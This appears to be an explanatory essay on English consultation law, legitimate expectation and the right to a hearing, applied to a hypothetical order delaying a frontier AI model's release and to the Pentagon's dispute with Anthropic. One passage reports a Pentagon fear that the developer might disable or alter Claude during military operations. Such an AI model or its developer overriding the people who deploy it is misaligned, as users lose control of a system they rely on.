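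The consultation lasted just under eight weeks. Officials had advised ministers that twelve would be preferable, and in July some wrote that an autumn announcement would not comply with the Gunning principles. Ministers went ahead because they wanted the savings to count in the Autumn Statement, the government's budget update, on 22 November, even though the changes could not take effect before 2025. The consultation also overlapped with another one on disability policy, and a white paper published six months earlier contained no hint of the proposal. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked the minister to consider an extension, but he did not grant one.

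The judge ruled that the time was too short for this group, which included people with cognitive impairments and people at risk of suicide. The misleading papers made this worse because people needed extra time to work out what the proposal meant and to take advice. He said that failing to explain the proposal, failing to give the real reasons and setting such a short deadline would each have made the consultation unlawful on its own.

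The part of the claim that failed is the most useful for a government with incomplete evidence. The claimant said that the department should have published estimates of how many people would lose money and how many would find work. The judge held that the department did not have to produce these before consulting. Its options covered five areas and could be combined in 432 ways, and it had rough estimates for only one combination. A public body can consult before it finishes its research, but it must give its reasons honestly.

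### Preferred options and closed minds

Public bodies usually have some idea of what they want to do before they consult, and the law allows this. In *Bailey* (2011), a dispute over Brent council's library closures, the Court of Appeal accepted that a body may consult on a preferred option or even a decision in principle, provided that it is still willing to change its mind. It can be difficult to tell whether a body with a strong preference is still willing to do so.

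In *Possible v Transport Secretary*, the climate charity Possible and a group opposed to expanding Leeds Bradford Airport argued that the government had not consulted on its Jet Zero Strategy at a formative stage. The July 2022 strategy set out how British aviation would reach net-zero emissions by 2050, mainly through cleaner fuels, new aircraft and greater efficiency. It contained no measures to limit the amount people fly. The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, had repeatedly recommended managing demand, and in April 2021 civil servants advised the minister to address the subject in the consultation. The claimants said he had instead treated limits on flying as a "red line".

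In May 2025, Mrs Justice Lang ruled for the government in *Possible (The 10:10 Foundation) v Secretary of State for Transport*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Challenges to the Jet Zero Strategy grounded*, where no statute requires consultation, the content of the duty depends heavily on the facts and does not necessarily extend to every discarded alternative. The claimants sought permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal listed their applications for 12 December 2025 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Group for Action on Leeds Bradford Airport v Secretary of State*, 2025).

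The main difference from *Moseley* is that the government disclosed its choice. Its 2021 consultation paper stated its view that aviation could reach net zero without direct limits on growth, and compared its plans with the Climate Change Committee's. The Committee's advice was public and campaigners knew it well, so anyone who disagreed could say why. In *Moseley*, Haringey's residents had read that the cut was inevitable. The case also differed from *Greenpeace* and *Clifford* because the Transport Secretary had not promised a full consultation on limiting demand, and the strategy did not take money from the people he was consulting.

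Leaving out an alternative can make a consultation unlawful. In 2002 the High Court ruled against the government for consulting on new airport capacity at Heathrow, Stansted and the Thames estuary but not at Gatwick. Gatwick was an obvious alternative, and people living near the other sites had a strong interest in arguing for it. A government that rules out an option early is less likely to lose a legal challenge if it says so, explains why and considers objections.

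The British consultation on AI and copyright shows the effect a stated preference can have outside the courts. In December 2024 the government asked for views on four options, including leaving the law unchanged, and said it preferred to let developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owner had opted out. The consultation lasted ten weeks and drew more than 11,500 responses. Only about 3 per cent of online questionnaire respondents chose the government's option, while most wanted to require a licence in every case.

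In March 2026 the government abandoned its preferred option. Its later response to a House of Lords committee repeated that it "no longer has a preferred option" and would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The consultation had opened well over a year earlier.

Legally, the government had done most things right. It set out the alternatives, gave its reasons and changed its position, which makes it hard to argue that its mind was closed. The consultation responses may not have caused the change, because musicians and authors had also campaigned loudly against the proposal, and the House of Lords had repeatedly voted for stronger protection for copyright owners. Most of the delay did not come from the legal duty. The consultation took ten weeks, and the government spent the rest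 of the time looking for a policy it could defend.

The fourth principle is usually the hardest for a claimant to use. Ministers may reject a view held by nearly all the respondents if they have considered it and have good reasons, and it is difficult to prove that they did not consider it. But such a claim can succeed. In 2022 the government repealed a rule that stopped agencies from supplying temporary workers to cover for strikers, relying on a 2015 consultation in which most respondents had opposed the repeal. The High Court quashed the new regulations in 2023 because the minister had not conscientiously considered the 2015 responses, as Wyard, Hirschmann and Thomas recount in their guide to the duty to consult. The minister had also failed to consider properly whether circumstances had changed enough to need a new consultation.

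### How long is long enough

A consultation has no legal minimum length unless a statute sets one. The government's code used to recommend at least twelve weeks, but since 2012 its guidance has recommended only a period proportionate to the subject. The courts ask whether people had enough time to do what the consultation was for. In a 1986 housing benefit case, Mr Justice Webster said that sufficient time need not be ample, but must be "at least enough to enable the relevant purpose to be fulfilled".

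How long a consultation must last depends on how many people the body is consulting, how complicated the proposal is and whether it came as a surprise. *Clifford* does not make eight weeks unlawful in general. A trade association with lawyers and technical staff might need only two or three weeks to respond to a short draft regulation on a subject it follows closely. Wyard and colleagues point out that urgency can also justify a short period. But the government lost the case they cite for this, *Luton* (2011), because the Education Secretary had cancelled school building projects without consulting the councils concerned.

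The 1986 case best shows the risk a minister takes by consulting experts for only a few days. The Social Services Secretary had a statutory duty to consult associations of local councils before changing the housing benefit regulations. Citing urgency, he gave them only days to comment on some of the changes. The associations had expertise in the existing scheme because their members ran it. The judge accepted that urgency could shorten the consultation period, but held that consultees still needed enough time to form a considered and informed view, and that these associations had not had it.

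### Three days and five developers

In the ten-day example, suppose the minister decides to make regulations for all developers and first consults the five companies that make frontier models. The draft would impose a 60-day delay on releasing any model that gives real help in attacking power-grid software. The companies have three days to respond.

The minister could meet the first principle by leaving real questions open, such as the length of the delay, the threshold for imposing it and whether a developer could release the model with the dangerous ability blocked. Announcing on the first day that the delay was certain would make this much harder. The minister could also meet the fourth principle, since officials can read five responses in a day. They would need to record that they had done so before the minister signed, and leave enough time to rewrite the draft if a company found a serious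 mistake.

The second principle would force the minister to share some sensitive information. The testers' finding is the reason for the regulations, and four of the five companies know nothing about it. Public bodies do not generally have to publish the expert advice they receive. Wyard and colleagues note an exception, however, for significant facts that consultees would otherwise not know and need in order to comment. At a minimum, the companies would need to know:

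- what kind of attack the model helps with, and how far it goes beyond tools that are already available;
- how the testers reached that conclusion, and how confident they are;
- what test result would bring a model within the regulations;
- why the minister chose 60 days, and what should happen in that time;
- why the minister does not think a voluntary request or an order against one company would be enough.

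The minister could withhold the instructions for an attack, the names of the vulnerable products and the full test transcripts. In a 2019 case about electronic dog collars, the High Court listed the questions that decide whether a gap in the information is unfair, including how important the information is to the decision, whether the public body had a good reason to withhold it and whether the gap stopped people from making a useful point. Protecting the power grid is a very good reason to withhold the details, but a much weaker reason to send the companies a draft that refers only to "security concerns", because they could not then say whether the threshold was sensible or the testers had made an error.

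The testers found the problem in one company's unreleased model, and the other four companies are its competitors. The minister could give the developer a fuller account and give the others a summary that does not name the developer. The summary would still have to give the true reason for the regulations. If it described them as routine preparation when one imminent release had prompted them, the minister would repeat the department's mistake in *Clifford*.

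The three-day deadline is the consultation's weakest point. Three days might be enough for a company to say whether the threshold makes technical sense, what the delay would cost and whether a safeguard would work as well. It would probably not be enough to repeat the government's tests or to comment on a permanent licensing scheme. The 1986 case suggests that expertise and urgency together do not justify a period too short for a considered response.

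The consultation would be more likely to be lawful if the minister proposed regulations that expired after a few months, with a full consultation before any replacement. The companies would then have a narrower question to answer in three days. Sending them the testers' summary before the draft was ready would also help, since they could start work early. If a company asked for one more day and the timetable allowed it, the minister would be wise to agree. Officials should also assume that a judge may read their emails. In *Clifford*, the government's own civil servants had warned that the timetable was too short, and Calver thought they were well placed to know.

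## Promises and past practice: the doctrine of legitimate expectation

Two of the four routes to a duty to consult, a promise and an established practice, belong to a wider doctrine called legitimate expectation. Courts use it to hold public bodies to what they have led people to expect, even when no statute requires them to act that way. The doctrine matters for frontier AI because British ministers have said a great deal about how they will treat developers but have put very little of it into law.

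The expectation must rest on something the public body said or did. A company has no claim just because it predicted, however sensibly, that ministers would leave it alone. The body must also have had the power to do what it promised, because a minister cannot override a statute by making a promise.

The doctrine protects three kinds of expectation:

- consultation: the body has promised to consult before it acts, or has consistently done so;
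- continued policy until notice: the body's past conduct has given particular people good reason to think a policy will last, so it must warn them and hear from them before ending it;
- an outcome: the body has promised a particular result, such as a home or a payment.

An expectation of consultation or notice is procedural, so the body can still make the change once it has followed the process. An expectation of a particular outcome is substantive and can prevent the change.

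### How clear the promise must be

In a 1990 tax case, Lord Justice Bingham said that a promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" to create a legitimate expectation. The Consultation Institute's *Legitimate Expectation* applies this test to two invented sentences from a strategy document. "We will consult on changes to the scheme" is a promise, but "we may seek views on options for reform" is not.

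The promise need not be addressed to anyone in particular. In 2018 the government said in its Victims Strategy that it would consult on a rule restricting compensation for crime victims who have unspent convictions. The government later consulted on the compensation scheme as a whole but did not ask about that rule. In *Mitchell* (2021), Mrs Justice Lang held that the strategy had created a legitimate expectation and ordered a fresh consultation.

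Past practice is harder to rely on than a promise. According to the Consultation Institute, the Court of Appeal looks for a practice "so settled, uniform and unequivocal" that abandoning it would be an abuse of power. Renewable energy firms failed this test in 2018 because the government had consulted on earlier subsidy changes only occasionally and on different questions. The practice must also closely match the decision in dispute, according to the Consultation Institute's *No Statutory Duty to Consult?* The British government's consultations on its AI white paper and on copyright would therefore not oblige it to consult on a power to delay model releases.

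### From a home for life to a cancelled scheme

*Coughlan* (1999), which also established the rule on voluntary consultations, is the leading authority on promises of an outcome. A road accident had left Ms Coughlan very severely disabled. The health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to a new unit, Mardon House, and assured them that it would be their "home for life". The authority later decided to close Mardon House because the unit had become uneconomic, according to Disability Rights UK's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*.

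The Court of Appeal ruled against the closure. It held that the strictness of review depends on what the body promised:

- If the body has only announced a general policy, it must take that policy into account before departing from it, and a court will intervene only if the decision is irrational.
- If the body has promised consultation, the court decides for itself whether there is an overriding reason to go without it.
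- If the body has promised an outcome, the court weighs fairness to the people concerned against the reasons for the change, and decides whether breaking the promise would be an abuse of power.

The residents had a strong case because there were few of them, the promise concerned where they would live for the rest of their lives, and keeping it would cost the authority only money. The authority had not offered them an equivalent home.

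Nine years later, the Court of Appeal's decision in *Bhatt Murphy*, also known as *R (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), showed how rarely such a claim will succeed. Since 1905, Home Secretaries had made discretionary payments to some victims of miscarriages of justice. On 19 April 2006, the Home Secretary ended the scheme immediately, except for applications he had already received. On the same day, the official who set the awards cut what he would allow for solicitors' fees. The old rates had been three to five times higher, according to the judgment. Nobody had consulted or warned the solicitors or the people still preparing applications.

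Both groups lost. Lord Justice Laws held that a long-running policy does not amount to a promise that it will continue, and that an expectation of an outcome requires a "specific undertaking" to a particular person or group. Moffett's *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* describes how he divided procedural expectations into two types. In the "paradigm case", a public body has given an unequivocal assurance that it will consult or give notice. In the "secondary case", it has given no assurance, but its past conduct has had such a "pressing and focussed" effect on particular people that they have good reason to expect the policy to continue for their benefit. Laws thought secondary cases and promises of an outcome were both exceptional.

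*Bhatt Murphy* weakens the position of a developer that has planned its business around light regulation. Even if the developer loses a lot of money when the policy changes, as the solicitors did, the loss does not mean that the government promised to keep the policy.

### Who must justify breaking a promise

Proving that a promise was made is most of what a claimant must do. *Paponette* (2010) was an appeal from Trinidad and Tobago to the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Taxi operators in Port of Spain objected to moving to a new terminus because a state bus company, their competitor, ran it. A minister assured them that the company would not control them, but the government later made regulations that required them to get permits from the company and pay it fees.

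The Privy Council held that once the operators had proved their expectation, the government had to identify the public interest that justified defeating it. The government had produced no evidence of such an interest. A court could not infer an overriding reason from "the bare fact" that a public body had broken its promise (quoted in Inner Temple Library, *Paponette and others v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago*, 2010). The government also had to show that it had taken its promise into account when it made the regulations.

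Haste makes it harder for a minister to justify breaking a promise, because the reasons have to exist when the minister decides and somebody has to record them. A department that forgets an old promise will struggle to show that it weighed the promise against the danger.

*Finucane* (2019) shows that a government can depart from a promise when it has reasons and can prove them. Loyalist gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989, and evidence later emerged that members of the security forces had colluded with the killers. In September 2004 the government told his widow and the House of Commons that it would hold a public inquiry. A new government took office in 2010, consulted on the form an inquiry should take, and in July 2011 chose instead a review by a lawyer who could not hold oral hearings.

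The UK Supreme Court held that the 2004 statements were an unequivocal promise, and that Mrs Finucane did not need to show that she had relied on it to her detriment. The government could depart from the promise only if it was fair to do so, and Goudie's *Legitimate Expectation* (2019) quotes Lord Kerr's statement that the court is "the arbiter of fairness". But Mrs Finucane lost on this ground. According to *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019), a promise is difficult to enforce once political issues have overtaken it, if ministers depart from it in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. She had alleged that the process was a sham, but there was no good evidence of that.

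She did win a declaration that no investigation had met the standards of the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024 ministers announced a public inquiry, twenty years after promising one.

### Why courts defer on high policy

In *Begbie* (1999), Lord Justice Laws said that the more a decision lies in the "macro-political field", the less closely courts will supervise it. Part of the reason is practical. A judge could see most of the consequences of enforcing the promise to Ms Coughlan, which affected eight residents and one health authority's budget, but a promise about defence or economic policy affects millions of people who are not in court. There is also a democratic reason, since a government could bind its successor if its promises on national policy were always enforceable.

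Ministers would certainly call frontier AI high policy, and *Finucane* would help them justify departing from a promise. A model that suddenly shows dangerous abilities is a good example of circumstances changing after a promise is made. But the argument is weaker when the promise was only to consult. Moffett points out that refusing to listen to people is usually harder to justify than reaching a decision they dislike.

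The Supreme Court's deference in Finucane may not extend to promises of consultation, even though the inquiry in that case was itself a procedure. In *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (Public Law for Everyone, 2019), the legal scholar Mark Elliott argued that a public inquiry differs from an ordinary procedure because it can be long, expensive and politically sensitive. Ordering one would therefore have raised the same concerns as ordering a change of policy. He thought the result defensible but the court's reasoning opaque.

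On that view, deference should depend on how burdensome the promise is to keep, not on how important the subject is. A week of talks with five AI companies is a small burden, even if the talks concern national security. The danger of waiting another week might be a good reason to break the promise, but the government would have to prove it.

### The ministers' letter of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Chancellor, the First Secretary of State and the Attorney General wrote to all ministers about speeding up government. The UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026) limits formal consultation to three situations: when a statute requires it, when it would be conspicuously unfair not to consult, and when ministers see a good case for it. Past promises and practice are not on the list, and the three ministers expect departments that have "historically consulted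 or previously promised to consult" to consider each case "afresh", with regard to what is fair in the circumstances.

This appears to conflict directly with the law on promises. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, inferred that the government was trying to limit the promise and practice routes, but doubted that its proposals would meaningfully narrow any of the four. A letter between ministers cannot change the common law, but it may affect how the doctrine applies, because ministers can change what people reasonably expect of them.

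The government has a good argument that a public announcement should be able to end a general practice of consulting, at least for decisions that a department has not yet begun. Under *Bhatt Murphy*, ministers are free to change general policies, and a practice of consulting is a kind of policy. Anyone who has read the published letter would also struggle to claim that they still expected a consultation merely because the department had held one last time.

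It is less clear that this letter has done so. It does not identify any practice that is ending, and ministers addressed it to one another, not to the people who are used to being consulted. A claimant could argue that "afresh" means only that departments must think again, not that they will stop consulting. Courts expect public bodies to be open about such changes. In *Save Britain's Heritage* (2018), ministers remained bound by a promise to give reasons after their department had quietly dropped the practice.

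A specific promise is harder to cancel. The government could cite *Finucane* and argue that its wish to act faster is a genuine policy, adopted openly and in good faith. But consulting always takes time, so if a wish for speed were enough, the government could break any promise to consult. *Paponette* requires a reason for breaking the particular promise, and a letter about government in general does not give one. Ministers would have a much better case if they could point to something that had changed since they made the promise, such as new test results.

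The letter has a lawful reading. A department that considers an old promise afresh, gives it proper weight and finds a strong reason to depart from it has done what the courts require. If it treats the promise as lapsed, it has probably acted unlawfully. The lawful reading also makes the letter itself difficult to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *A* (2021) that guidance is unlawful only if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct. A company would do better to wait for a decision that breaks a promise and challenge that decision.

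The letter may have more effect on departments' future promises. Officials who know that "we will consult" can bind them have a reason to write "we may seek views" instead, so the doctrine tends to reward governments that promise less.

Ministers have nonetheless kept making commitments. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that regulations and "consultation with industry" would follow. If ministers used words that definite, a developer could reasonably expect a consultation before the regulations, and the government could hardly say that a letter written six weeks earlier had cancelled it. The promise may matter a good deal, since a new clause in the same bill would, according to Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece *Britain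 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models.

### Were the government's statements on AI promises?

The fullest official statement on frontier AI is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response by the technology department, DSIT, to its consultation on the white paper. Its clearest promise concerns government purchasing. DSIT planned a minimum standard for companies selling AI products and services, and wrote that "We will consult on introducing this as a mandatory requirement" for public sector procurement. The promise is specific and unqualified, closely resembles the one in *Mitchell*, and would probably create an expectation of consultation. Consulting only on the content of the standard would not meet that expectation, because DSIT promised to consult on making the standard compulsory.

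The passages on regulating developers are much vaguer. DSIT wrote that the government "would consider introducing binding measures if we determined" that existing safeguards were no longer adequate. It added that, before legislating, ministers would need to be confident that the rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation. Ministers would judge whether these conditions were met, and "would consider" commits them to nothing, though a developer might read the passage as a promise not to regulate until then. The passage describes one government's thinking about a policy, which the next government was free to change.

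DSIT also said that if its new testing body, now the AI Security Institute, found a dangerous ability in a model, it would, "where appropriate, address risks by engaging the developer on suitable safety mitigations". This is the nearest DSIT came to promising a developer a conversation before the government acts. But "where appropriate" is the kind of qualification that defeats a claim, because the Institute could decide that a conversation was not appropriate.

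Manifesto pledges are weaker still. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a Liberal Democrat peer complained eighteen months later that neither a bill nor the promised consultation had appeared. A campaign group could not enforce the pledge. In *Begbie*, the Court of Appeal held that opposition politicians do not speak for a public authority, so their statements do not bind the government they later form. In *Wheeler* (2008), the High Court refused to enforce a promised referendum on the proposed EU constitution when the government ratified the Lisbon Treaty instead. The promise covered a different treaty, and the court thought such a promise was a political matter in any case.

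A statement by a serving minister is different because the minister speaks for the government. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that "a consultation that brings in all the relevant parties will be launched" on AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He gave no date or proposal, but his wording was definite. By November another minister could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the government would seek international agreement first, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

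Lord Vallance's promise is of little use in court, however clear it was. While ministers have no proposal, a judge has nothing to order them to consult on. If they introduce a bill without consulting, the *Greyhound Board* reasoning protects them. And if they regulate developers under some other Act, they can say, as the government did in *Wheeler*, that the promise was about something else.

The government's voluntary agreements with developers contain firmer commitments, but mostly from the companies. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company gives the Institute priority technical access to its frontier models for 36 months. The document is "voluntary, not legally binding", and the same words appear in the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding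 between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*.

That disclaimer rules out a claim for breach of contract, but not automatically a legitimate expectation, which can arise without a contract, as it did for Ms Coughlan. But a court would treat the disclaimer as a strong sign that neither side meant to be bound. The larger obstacle is that the published terms contain no promise about how the government would use its powers against a company that takes part.

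### Reliance in the United States and prudence in the EU

American courts do not generally make agencies keep policy promises, but they do check whether an agency has properly explained a change of policy. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) concerned the broadcasting regulator's decision to start punishing isolated swear words on television. The Supreme Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one. The reasons must be more detailed if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

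The Trump administration failed this test in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). It had ended a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children live and work there. The government argued that nobody could rely on the programme, because the memorandum creating it said that it conferred no rights, and permits lasted only two years. Chief Justice Roberts replied that these points affected how much weight the reliance deserved, but the department had to weigh it and had not. An American developer that relied on a voluntary agreement could likewise argue that a "not legally binding" clause does not excuse an agency from weighing that reliance.

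*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) limits that argument. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids said the FDA had told them what evidence to submit and then rejected their applications for lacking something else. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had not changed its position on the main points, because its guidance had left its options open. It sent a narrower issue about the companies' marketing plans back to the lower court.

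The American test is easier to meet than the English one but gives claimants less protection. An American company can rely on an existing policy without proving a promise, but if it wins, the agency can usually make the same change again with a better explanation. An English claimant must show a clear promise, and may then be able to hold the government to it.

For a legitimate expectation to arise, EU law requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. It also applies a "prudent operator" test, under which a business cannot complain of a change that a prudent and well-informed business would have foreseen. AI developers would find this test difficult to meet, because the AI Act allows the Commission to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a prudent developer would foresee that it might do so.

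The EU courts have been more generous to people who lose out because they joined a voluntary scheme. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted European payments to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules based each farmer's quota on sales in a year when Mulder had sold none. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to expect not to suffer precisely because he had taken part.

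### The volunteer who is told to wait

In the ten-day example, suppose the developer has a voluntary testing agreement like the published ones. It gave government testers early access to the model, and their findings led the minister to order it to delay the release. The developer would feel badly treated, especially if a competitor that refused testing can release a similar model on time. But it has no legitimate expectation of avoiding an order, because nobody promised that cooperation would protect it from one. The *Mulder* argument would not help much even in the EU, since the minister is responding to what the model can do, not to the developer's decision to take part.

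The developer has a better chance with an expectation about process. If the testers have always discussed their findings with it before telling ministers, it could point to a settled practice. The minister would answer that those discussions were about test reports, and that there is no practice for delay orders because the government has never made one before. The developer's case would be stronger if the agreement contained a sentence such as "we will hear the developer's response before taking any action on our findings". The minister would find it very hard to justify breaking such a clear promise to one company when it could be kept in a day or two.

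If the minister had promised 30 days' notice, keeping the promise would delay the order until after the model's release in ten days. The minister could still make the order before the release, but would need to record the promise, the evidence of danger and why the developer could not have longer notice.

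## Notice and a hearing before a measure against one company

A developer may have a right to be heard if the government aims a measure at it by name, even if it cannot point to a promise. English courts developed the duty to hear the affected party long before governments began consulting the public. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a London builder had started a house without giving the local board the notice that a statute required. The statute let the board demolish such buildings, and the board pulled the house down without warning him. He won damages because the judges held that the board should have heard him first, although the statute did not require a hearing.

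The duty is strict because a measure against one company usually rests on an accusation that may be wrong, and the company is often the best source of evidence about it. A general rule usually rests on a judgement about a whole industry, which a minister can make without evidence from any particular firm. A company singled out also has fewer allies, because a rule that hurts every developer gives them all a reason to lobby Parliament, while an order against one of them may please its competitors.

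The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in two Denver tax cases. In *Londoner* (1908), the city charged individual landowners for paving a street based on how much each had benefited, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent, and the Court held that no owner had a right to a hearing. Justice Holmes reasoned that people protect themselves against general rules through their power over those who make the rules.

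### Bank Mellat and the Treasury

The leading modern English case is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. In October 2009 the Treasury used a power in the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 to ban the whole UK financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. Ministers believed the bank had provided services to organisations involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury made the order on a Friday without warning the bank, and the order took effect on the Monday morning.

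The order took the form of legislation. It bound thousands of British financial firms, not the bank, and Parliament approved it within 28 days, as required. The Treasury argued that ministers making this kind of legislation had no duty to give the bank a hearing.

Six of the nine judges disagreed. Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, called advance notice of a drastic measure "one of the oldest principles of what would now be called public law". He looked past the form of the order to its effect, which was to shut one bank and one shipping line out of the British financial system. He gave four reasons why fairness required the Treasury to hear the bank first:

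- the order would do the bank serious and perhaps lasting harm;
- it took effect almost at once, before Parliament had considered it;
- the Treasury had only one or two companies to contact;
- the case against the bank consisted of specific factual claims, mostly about things the bank knew and might be able to refute.

The majority accepted that a government sometimes has to act without warning, for example when a suspect would move money out of reach before officials could freeze it. But it found no such difficulty in this case. The Treasury could have put its main allegations, which concerned the bank's dealings with particular customers, to the bank without revealing its sources.

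The majority could also point to mistakes that a hearing might have corrected. The Treasury had wrongly thought that the Iranian state controlled the bank. It knew that the bank had served some suspect customers but learned the circumstances only when the bank went to court. Lord Sumption treated notice as a matter of good administration as well as fairness, because the Treasury would have made a better decision if it had asked the bank.

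Lord Hope, Lord Reed and Lord Carnwath dissented on this point. Lord Hope saw no room for judges to add a further step, because Parliament had already chosen the target's protections, which were its own approval of the order and a special right to ask the High Court to set the order aside. The Court of Appeal was similarly reluctant in *BMA* to add to consultation duties that Parliament had spelled out. The majority answered that a right to sue afterwards does not replace a hearing beforehand, especially when the harm may be hard to reverse.

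A narrower majority, five to four, also held that the order was disproportionate, because the Treasury had not justified treating Bank Mellat differently from other Iranian banks. Those banks posed much the same risk, and the Treasury thought ordinary controls were enough for them. A minister who stops one AI model while similar models remain on sale could face the same objection. The bank later sued the Treasury for damages, and they settled in 2019.

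Parliament can still displace the duty if it does so clearly. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, ministers notify people of sanctions only after deciding to impose them. A statute on frontier AI could set the same rule for orders against developers.

### The American test

In the United States the right to a hearing comes partly from statutes and partly from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". To claim a hearing under the Fifth Amendment, a company must first show that the government has taken something the due process clause protects. Damage to its reputation alone is not enough. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, it must also have lost a legal right or status, such as the right to compete for government contracts.

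Courts then decide how much process the company should have had by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. The *Mathews* test weighs three things:

- the importance of the interest that the government has taken away;
- the risk that the procedure used will produce a mistake, and how far extra steps would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those extra steps.

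The Supreme Court decided that the government could stop the man's payments before giving him a full hearing, so the test does not always require a hearing first. But lower courts have developed a stricter rule for companies and groups that the government labels security threats.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, applied that rule in *Hesai v. Department of Defense* on 18 August 2026. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which barred it from some government contracts and funding. The court held that the listing had taken away a protected interest. Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company before the decision, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing. The court left the listing in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon to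 repair the procedure.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Five weeks later, a panel of the same court took a very different view of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked the company to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

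Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events that followed, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

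At 3:47 pm on 27 February, President Trump instructed every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company and that, "effective immediately", no firm doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. He ended the post with "This decision is final."

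Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Michael gave several reasons in the memorandum. Anthropic had insisted on terms narrower than the law required, had taken the dispute to the press, and had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during fighting. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the posts, Amodei had told the Pentagon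 that the company did not object to that use.

### Two statutes with different notice rules

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its information systems, and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ on who counts as a risk and on when the Pentagon must notify the supplier of its decision.

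| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Also extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond |
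| Exception for urgency | None needed | Section 4713(c) lets the agency delay notice |
| Court | Federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The exception in section 4713(c), which Hegseth used, applies when the head of an agency determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must still give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

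The first rulings came quickly and conflicted. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the presidential instruction, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes her as writing that the company had received "no notice or opportunity to respond", which probably violated its right to due process. Her injunction restored the situation that existed before the posts but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

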